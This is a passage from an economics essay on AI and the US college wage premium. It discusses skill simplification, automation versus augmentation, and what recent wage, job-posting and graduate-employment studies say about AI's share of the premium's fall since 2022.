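Althoff and Reichardt treat the paralegal's case as a third kind of technical change, which they call simplification. In the June 2026 version of their model, simplification lowers the skill a task requires, whereas augmentation makes everyone equally more productive at it. The paralegal's case doesn't fit augmentation well, because a lawyer who could already draft the contract gains much less from the help, and it isn't automation, because no machine takes over the task. Simplification resembles Acemoglu and Restrepo's standardisation.

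They measure skills and requirements on a scale from 1 to 7. If a worker's skill falls short of what the task requires by g points, productivity is multiplied by

exp(−0.044 · g²)

Althoff and Reichardt estimated the value 0.044 from the careers of Americans whom a survey has followed since 1979. Because g is squared, simplification helps the least qualified most. The table shows the effect of lowering one requirement from 6 to 5, with productivity given as a percentage of what the worker would achieve with no shortfall.

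| Worker's skill | Task requires 6 | Task requires 5 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67% | 84% | +25% |
| 5 | 96% | 100% | +4.5% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | None |

To simulate AI, Althoff and Reichardt asked several language models how much time AI would save on each of 19,530 tasks, which tasks it could do alone, and how much it would lower the skills required. In their scenario of moderate progress, average wages rise by 28% in the long run, and the ratio between wages at the 90th and 10th percentiles falls by 24%. Time savings, automation and lower skill requirements contribute very differently to these results.

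| Kind of change | Effect on average wages | Effect on inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | +22% | Small |
| Automation | +8% | Small |
| Simplification | −3% | Accounts for the fall |

Without simplification, inequality would rise slightly. Simplification makes people more productive but lowers average wages, because workers in the model build skills by doing tasks that are a little too hard for them, and they learn less if AI makes those tasks easy.

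The occupations that gain the most jobs in the simulation are often those whose relative wages fall the most, because simplification lets more people in. Autor and Thompson expect the same combination when machines take over the expert part of a job. Wages and employment therefore can't distinguish simplification from the automation of expert tasks, though the labour share might.

Simplification also shows why the choice between automation and augmentation is too coarse for studying the skill premium. In the standard equation, helping all workers equally leaves the premium unchanged, while helping mainly less skilled workers lowers it if σ is above one. Establishing that AI only helps workers would therefore not be enough to determine its effect on the premium.

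The sizes of these effects are much less certain than the distinction. The language models' answers determine the estimated amount of each kind of change, and augmentation is whatever time saving remains after subtracting simplification. The gain from automation depends on an assumed cost saving of 27%. Augmentation and automation have little effect on inequality partly because Althoff and Reichardt set the elasticity of substitution between occupations at 1.57. With a higher value, productivity gains in well-paid occupations would widen pay gaps more. They also assume at first that everyone adopts AI. When they make adoption more costly for less skilled workers, in line with current use, the average wage gain shrinks from 28% to 0.3%, and the fall in the wage ratio shrinks from 24% to 15%.

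Job advertisements provide some evidence beyond wages and employment. Althoff and Reichardt used Autor and Thompson's idea of expert words to measure expertise in a large sample of American postings. Before 2022, expertise showed no unusual trend in occupations that the language models predicted AI would simplify more. By early 2026, it had fallen in those occupations relative to others, by about 0.4 standard deviations for each standard deviation of predicted simplification. Employers seem to be asking for less expertise, unless they have only changed how they write advertisements.

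The employment data are harder to reconcile with simplification. If AI were opening skilled occupations to less qualified people, beginners should find it easier to enter them, but in exposed industries they have found it harder. Perhaps AI has so far automated beginners' tasks faster than it has simplified other workers' tasks, or perhaps employers have been slow to hire less qualified people for work that has become easier. The model's wage figures are for an economy that has fully adjusted to AI, so a few years of data can't refute them.

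### One worker's automation, another's augmentation

In *The Turing Transformation*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) question whether the distinction between automation and augmentation is useful. Some economists want AI researchers to build tools that help people instead of imitating them. Agrawal and colleagues reply that a system designed to automate one task often helps people with other tasks, and sometimes with whole jobs. They argue that the effect on inequality depends on whose tasks the system automates.

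Suppose AI can diagnose skin conditions as well as a dermatologist. This automates the expert part of a dermatologist's job. But a nurse who could already treat these conditions but not diagnose them can now handle the whole case. In pay and employment data, the AI would look like a substitute for dermatologists and a help to nurses, even though it does the same task in both cases. Agrawal and colleagues call this possibility the Turing Transformation. Automating a scarce skill lets more people do the rest of the work, which can raise their incomes and reduce inequality.

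Technology that complements people with rare skills can, however, increase inequality and hollow out the middle class, according to a Rotman School of Management article that makes the same argument. Automation also does not always help other workers in an obvious way. Brookings' *The Turing Transformation*, an earlier version of the paper, describes the automatic telephone switch, which almost eliminated a job that had employed more than 200,000 Americans. Any benefit went to people who made phone calls, and would not have appeared in pay data for telephone operators.

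This is a strong argument against judging a technology by its effect on a single occupation, but a weaker one for abandoning the distinction between automation and augmentation. In the dermatology example, the premium falls both because dermatologists lose a task to capital and because nurses become more productive. The first change shifts income to whoever owns the AI and the second shifts it to nurses, so a researcher who wants to know who receives the income still has to separate them.

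## What explains the fall in the US college premium since 2022?

*The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era*, a September 2026 working paper by José Azar, Mireia Giné and Javier Sanz-Espín, documents the recent fall in the premium. It uses the Current Population Survey (CPS), the US government's monthly household survey, to compare the hourly pay of workers aged 16 to 64 who have at least a bachelor's degree with that of all workers who don't. According to The College Investor's *Student Debt Hit $1.86 Trillion As The Payoff From A College Degree* (2026), graduates earned about 51% more in 1979. The gap peaked in the mid-2010s, stood at 87% in 2022 and fell to 78% by 2026, about where it was in the mid-1990s. The fall since 2022 is 5.1 log points, from 0.626 to 0.575.

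Two other studies define the premium differently and stop before most of the fall: *Explaining Stagnation in the College Wage Premium* (Bengali, Valletta and Zhao, 2025) and the Cleveland Fed's *Demand for College Labor in the 21st Century* (2025). The first study's figures for 1980 and 2000 come from the Minneapolis Fed.

| Study | Comparison | Early figure | 2000 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
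| Bengali and colleagues | Weekly pay, bachelor's degree only against high school only | 39% in 1980 | 79% | 75% in 2023 |
| Cleveland Fed | Weekly pay, all graduates against all others | About 60% in the late 1960s | Over 100% | About 90% in 2022 |
| September 2026 paper | Hourly pay, all graduates against all others | 51% in 1979 | – | 78% in 2026 |

All three show a steep rise after about 1980 and little or no growth in the decade before 2022. The BLS medians for full-time workers also show a recent fall. The ratio of college graduates' weekly pay to high school graduates' fell from a peak of 1.85 to 1.78, a drop of about 4 log points.

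After inflation, graduates' hourly pay fell by about 2% between 2022 and 2026, the first such fall since the series began in 1979. Other workers' pay rose by about 3.3%, so their gains account for roughly three-fifths of the narrowing. AI could still explain more than the remaining two-fifths, because in the Bloom model it can narrow the premium by raising other workers' pay, and because graduates' pay might have risen without AI.

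### Did demand for graduates fall?

The September 2026 paper attributes the fall in the premium to lower relative demand for graduates. In its model, which covers 1914 to 2026, this demand fell in every year after 2022 and had never had a sustained fall before. This conclusion depends on how fast the relative supply of graduates grew and on σ, the elasticity of substitution between graduates and other workers.

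In the standard equation, each log point of growth in relative supply lowers the premium by 1/σ log points. If σ is 1.4, a 5.1 log point fall in the premium means demand also fell, unless relative supply grew by more than 7.1 log points. If σ is 4, the threshold is 20.4 log points.

The Cleveland Fed's projections give a rough idea of how fast the relative supply of graduates actually grew. They extend the trend since 2000, which raises graduates' share of effective labour from about 50% to 60% in twenty years. The ratio of graduate to other labour then rises from 1 to 1.5, or about 2 log points a year. The table assumes this rate for 2022 to 2026, which gives a total of 8 log points.

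| σ | Supply growth that would explain the whole fall | Effect of 8 points of supply growth on the premium | Left for demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 7.1 | −5.7 | +0.6 |
| 2 | 10.2 | −4.0 | −1.1 |
| 4 | 20.4 | −2.0 | −3.1 |
| 6 | 30.6 | −1.3 | −3.8 |

With Katz and Murphy's elasticity of 1.4, if the number of graduates kept growing at its trend rate, that growth explains the whole fall, and demand for graduates rose slightly. At that elasticity, demand fell only if supply grew more slowly than its trend. With the higher elasticities that recent studies support, demand clearly fell.

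The weaker claim that demand growth slowed does not depend on σ. The premium was roughly flat in the years before 2022, so growth in demand must have been offsetting growth in supply. If supply kept growing at the same rate, demand added about 5 log points less to the premium over these four years than it would have on its earlier path. This slowdown needs explaining whether or not demand fell.

Automation could explain the fall in the premium if graduates lost 7% of their tasks with σ at 1.4, or 20% with σ at 4. Slower growth in graduates' relative efficiency could also explain it, if the shortfall were 18% with σ at 1.4, or only 7% with σ at 4. If graduates receive about a third of output, an 18% shortfall in their own efficiency would slow TFP growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year, which would be hard to miss. A 7% shortfall would slow it by about half a point. If graduates' relative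 efficiency fell short because other workers became more efficient, TFP growth would rise.

### The slowdown before AI

Growth in demand for graduates slowed long before ChatGPT. Bengali and colleagues fitted a version of the standard equation to data for 1961 to 2023, with separate groups by age and sex. The estimates that fit the years up to 1996 overpredict the 2023 premium by about 25 log points. To fit the later years, the annual trend in favour of graduates has to fall to a quarter of its earlier size, and σ has to rise from about 2.5 to about 6.

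Bengali and colleagues conclude that demand began to push the premium down around 2010. Job advertisements are consistent with this. According to the Minneapolis Fed, the ratio of online postings requiring a degree to those not requiring one fell from 1.2 in 2010 to 0.6 by 2020. Bengali told the Minneapolis Fed that she would not attribute the pattern specifically to AI, because it began too early.

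This seems to contradict the September 2026 paper, in which demand first fell persistently after 2022. Different elasticities could explain the disagreement. If σ is low, a growing supply of graduates lowers the premium sharply, so demand must have risen quickly to keep the premium flat. Supply has little effect if σ is high, and a flat premium then means demand was nearly flat too. The slowdown in demand growth after 2000 is better established than the fall in demand after 2010. In Bengali and colleagues' preferred model, a larger supply of graduates eventually raises the premium, which makes demand look weaker than it was. They hesitate to take that result seriously.

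The Cleveland Fed study, which sets σ at 5, finds that graduates' relative efficiency doubled after 1963 but stopped growing around 2000. With σ at 1.5, relative efficiency would have had to rise 48-fold, which the study considers implausible. This measure reflects the quality of graduates as well as technology, so technology may have continued to favour graduates while their average skills declined relative to other workers'. That would be another case of two opposing effects masking each other, and it would not involve AI.

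The same study projects that, if efficiency growth stays neutral, the increase in graduates alone will lower the premium from 89% to 76% by 2042, a fall of 13 percentage points in twenty years. The September 2026 paper reports a fall of 9 points in four years, so the earlier slowdown explains why the premium stopped rising but not why it then fell so fast, at least if σ is high.

Katz (2025), in *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology*, finds that the standard model explains the college premium well from 1914 until about 2015 but then predicts too high a premium, especially after the pandemic. Katz's production function contains both the relative efficiency of skilled workers and the share of work activities allocated to them. He counts a rise in either as skill-biased technical change, so the model does not separate automation from labour-augmenting progress. In the slides for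 the same talk, he lists remote work, AI, tight labour markets and inflation as possible causes of the recent gap between the predicted and actual premium, each with a question mark.

### Raises at the bottom and the technology slump

Tight labour markets are a serious alternative explanation to AI. Employers struggled to fill low-paid jobs after the pandemic, so they had to pay more. Bengali and colleagues cite research by Autor, Dube and McGrew showing that less educated workers' wages grew faster during the pandemic and early recovery. A researcher using the standard equation would record these raises as a fall in graduates' relative efficiency, even though technology had not changed.

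The evidence for this compression depends on the data used. Bengali and colleagues calculated weekly pay from annual earnings and found that the premium rose slightly after the pandemic. They suggest the difference may come from using weekly instead of hourly pay. Compression was also strongest before 2022, so it explains the later fall only if low-wage workers kept getting raises.

Minimum wages can have a similar effect. Katz cites a 2024 study by Vogel in which accounting for the minimum wage makes the slowdown in demand for graduates since the 1990s look smaller.

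Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, and technology companies that had expanded during the pandemic cut back on hiring. Many of the occupations most exposed to AI are in that industry, so a simple comparison before and after ChatGPT would overstate AI's effect. Hill (2026) concludes in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market* that new research strengthens the evidence for AI's role but doesn't rule out that the cutback in technology hiring also contributed.

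### Where the estimate of 28% comes from

To estimate AI's share of the fall, the September 2026 paper uses an index of exposure, defined as the fraction of an occupation's tasks that a language model could do or speed up. In 2022, the average score was 0.473 for graduates and 0.302 for non-graduates. According to the abstract on Marginal Revolution, by 2026 moving from zero to full exposure lowered wages by 8.6 log points relative to 2022.

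Multiplying 8.6 by the exposure gap of 0.171 gives about 1.5 log points, a little over a quarter of the 5.1-point fall. The paper puts AI's share at 28% to 32%, according to The College Investor, and describes the patterns as "noncausal".

This estimate measures the effect of exposure rather than automation, because the index counts tasks that AI speeds up in the same way as tasks it takes over. Faster labour-augmenting progress could have produced the estimate, since technology that only helps workers can still reduce demand for them. Progress that raised pay equally in every occupation would cancel out of the comparison, so it could not have produced the estimate.

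*The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026), by the same economists, compares more and less exposed occupations within industries that rely on office and knowledge work. By 2025, median hourly pay in occupations at the 90th percentile of exposure had fallen by 4.9% relative to pay in those at the 10th, with no detectable change in employment. In a separate dataset built from online profiles and job postings, starting pay fell by 10.8% by 2026. The fall was about 7.5% for junior positions and 3.2% for mid-level ones, with no clear change for senior positions.

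Comparing occupations within an industry removes the effect of any slump that hits the whole industry equally. Azar and colleagues also control for how often an occupation's advertisements mention remote work, since people may accept lower pay to work from home. The results hold under both checks, and also when occupations are allowed to respond differently to economic shocks.

Workers in exposed occupations also became less likely to move directly to another job, and their decisions to leave became less sensitive to pay. The annual rate of direct moves fell by 2.8 percentage points more at the 90th percentile of exposure than at the 10th, a difference equal to 29% of the earlier rate. Azar and colleagues infer that employers gained power over wages because exposed workers had fewer other jobs to move to. If so, part of the fall in pay reflects bargaining, and estimates from the usual equations,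 which assume competitive wages, would wrongly count that part as lower productivity.

The Dallas Fed comparison of 205 occupations fits poorly with a large effect of AI. It found no relationship between exposure to AI and wage growth over much the same period as the relative fall of 4.9% over three years, which is about 1.6 percentage points a year. The samples differ, because the Dallas Fed compared occupations across the whole economy, but the 28% estimate relies on the same contrast between office work and manual work.

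*Nine Raters, One Index* follows the hourly pay of 279,709 British employees from 2017 to early 2026. Pay in more exposed occupations fell by 2.7 log points, relative to less exposed ones, between 2017–19 and 2022, and by another 2.0 points after ChatGPT. The trend did not break when ChatGPT arrived, since pay fell by about 0.7 to 0.8 points a year in both periods. If the same thing happened in the United States, the 28% would mostly reflect an older trend. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) raises the same objection.

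### A lower return to schooling

*Practice Makes Perfect*, by Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, gives better evidence of a break in late 2022. It estimates how much an extra year of schooling adds to pay within an occupation. Before ChatGPT's release, a year added about 7.5 log points in the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI. That return then fell by 0.55 points relative to the least exposed quarter, or about 2.2 points for a four-year degree.

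There was no such trend before the release. The result doesn't appear if the researchers instead date the change to the start of the pandemic, and leaving out the technology sector makes little difference. A slump in technology or a long-running decline in demand for graduates therefore can't easily explain the result.

Uniform progress can't explain it either, because it would raise pay by the same percentage at every level of schooling. But progress that helped less educated workers more would lower the return to schooling, and this is close to what the paper's own model describes. In that model, pay depends on practical judgement and on codified knowledge, the kind that people can write down and teach. A worker's codified knowledge is E, and AI adds an amount M that is the same for everyone in the occupation. In the simplest version, the return to schooling is proportional to

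E / (E + M)

If M is zero, the fraction is one. The estimated fall of about 7% implies that M is about 8% of E, so AI would have given a typical worker in these occupations 8% more codified knowledge. In this model nobody loses a task, and the return to schooling falls because the same added knowledge is worth proportionally more to people who know less. Automation of textbook tasks could produce the same estimate, so the result is good evidence that AI affected the premium, but not that it did so by automating tasks.

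The paper also identifies a problem with the CPS pay data. To protect privacy, the survey does not publish the exact earnings of the highest-paid workers. Until March 2023, it recorded them all at $2,884.61 a week. In April 2023, it began replacing that cap with the average pay of the top 3% of earners, which is higher. The cap affected 11.5% of workers in the most exposed occupations, many of them highly educated, and only 0.7% in the least exposed.

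Graduates' recorded pay therefore rose in 2023 even if their actual pay did not. Levy Yeyati and colleagues applied the same artificial cap to every year and got almost the same result, a fall of 0.53 points. But a researcher who uses the published figures unadjusted will understate the fall in the premium. This may help explain why a 2026 paper by Absawy, which also combines CPS data with AI exposure, found that the premium had risen.

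### New graduates and job advertisements

New graduates depend more than others on current hiring, so any effect of AI should appear among them early. *Graduating Into Disruption*, a Census Bureau study by Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026), measures each subject's exposure to AI by the jobs its graduates usually take. If half the graduates in a subject become programmers, with an exposure score of 0.8, and half become teachers, with a score of 0.4, the subject scores 0.6. The study uses the jobs graduates took before AI spread, so graduates' responses to AI can't affect the measure.

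For new graduates in the most exposed subjects, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, according to the Census Bureau's summary. Part of the fall in earnings came from graduates moving into lower-paying sectors.

Such a loss barely changes the average premium. Suppose careers last forty years, so four years of new graduates make up a tenth of all graduates, and a quarter of those new graduates studied the most exposed subjects. A 13% loss for that quarter lowers average graduate pay by about 0.3%. The premium can therefore greatly understate AI's effect on the people it affects first.

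The Census results don't show whether AI replaced new graduates or made experienced workers so productive that firms needed fewer beginners. In the second case, labour-augmenting progress would be responsible. The technology slump could also explain part of the loss, because computing is among the subjects most exposed to AI.

In *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact* (Dallas Fed, September 2026), Dodini and Smith address that problem by comparing occupations within the same industry. They measure exposure by the share of an occupation's tasks that people hand over to Anthropic's Claude in practice. In Texas, occupations with a share 10 percentage points higher had 5% fewer job advertisements by the end of 2023 and about 8% fewer by early 2025. National data gave similar results. Existing firms cut advertisements by about as much as the market as a whole, so the fall did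 not come from new companies that needed fewer people.

Dodini and Smith estimate that AI reduced total online job postings in Texas by 2.6% in 2025. They also report that Texas administrative data suggest an effect on the employment and earnings of recent graduates.

Job advertisements can fall without employment falling, because many are for replacing people who have left. Azar and colleagues found that exposed workers were changing jobs much less often, which could explain why postings fell while employment in exposed occupations showed no detectable change. Efficiency gains could also reduce postings if customers don't want much more output.

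Unemployment shows no such effect so far. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) examined June to August 2026, when new graduates were looking for work. Their unemployment did not rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same when Fairlie and Wu included people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. This is compatible with the Census findings if graduates in exposed subjects mostly took worse jobs, or if they are too few to affect the average for all recent graduates. Fairlie and Wu also found some evidence that unemployment rose more in occupations that allow remote work, which supports one of the alternatives on Katz's list.

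### Does the fall understate or overstate AI's effect?

The estimate of 1.5 log points could be too low for two reasons. It covers only differences between occupations, so it probably misses much of the narrowing within them that Levy Yeyati and colleagues found. It is also net of any gains AI brought to exposed workers. If AI made graduates 5% more efficient relative to others, it raised the premium by 1.4 points, assuming σ is 1.4. The displacement effect would then be 2.9 points, and graduates would have lost about 4% of their tasks instead of 2%.

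The estimate could be too high if pay in less exposed jobs rose for other reasons. Construction workers, movers and cleaners have very low exposure scores, and a shortage of these workers would raise their pay and look like an effect of AI on everyone else. The British trend since 2017 makes this a real possibility.

Uniform progress probably matters little here. In the Bloom model, it hides AI's effect only to the extent that labour efficiency keeps pace with AI capital, and AI capital has grown much faster than labour efficiency since 2022.

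The next table shows what else must have happened to demand if the 1.5 points are correct. It uses the same assumption as before about the supply of graduates.

| σ | Total effect of demand on the premium | AI exposure | All other demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | +0.6 | −1.5 | +2.1 |
| 2 | −1.1 | −1.5 | +0.4 |
| 4 | −3.1 | −1.5 | −1.6 |
| 6 | −3.8 | −1.5 | −2.3 |

If σ is 1.4, something else raised demand for graduates by more than AI lowered it. Skill-biased progress could have done this if it made graduates about 7% more efficient relative to other workers over the four years. If σ is 4 or 6, other forces also pushed the premium down, and attributing the whole fall in demand to AI would overstate its role by a factor of two or more.
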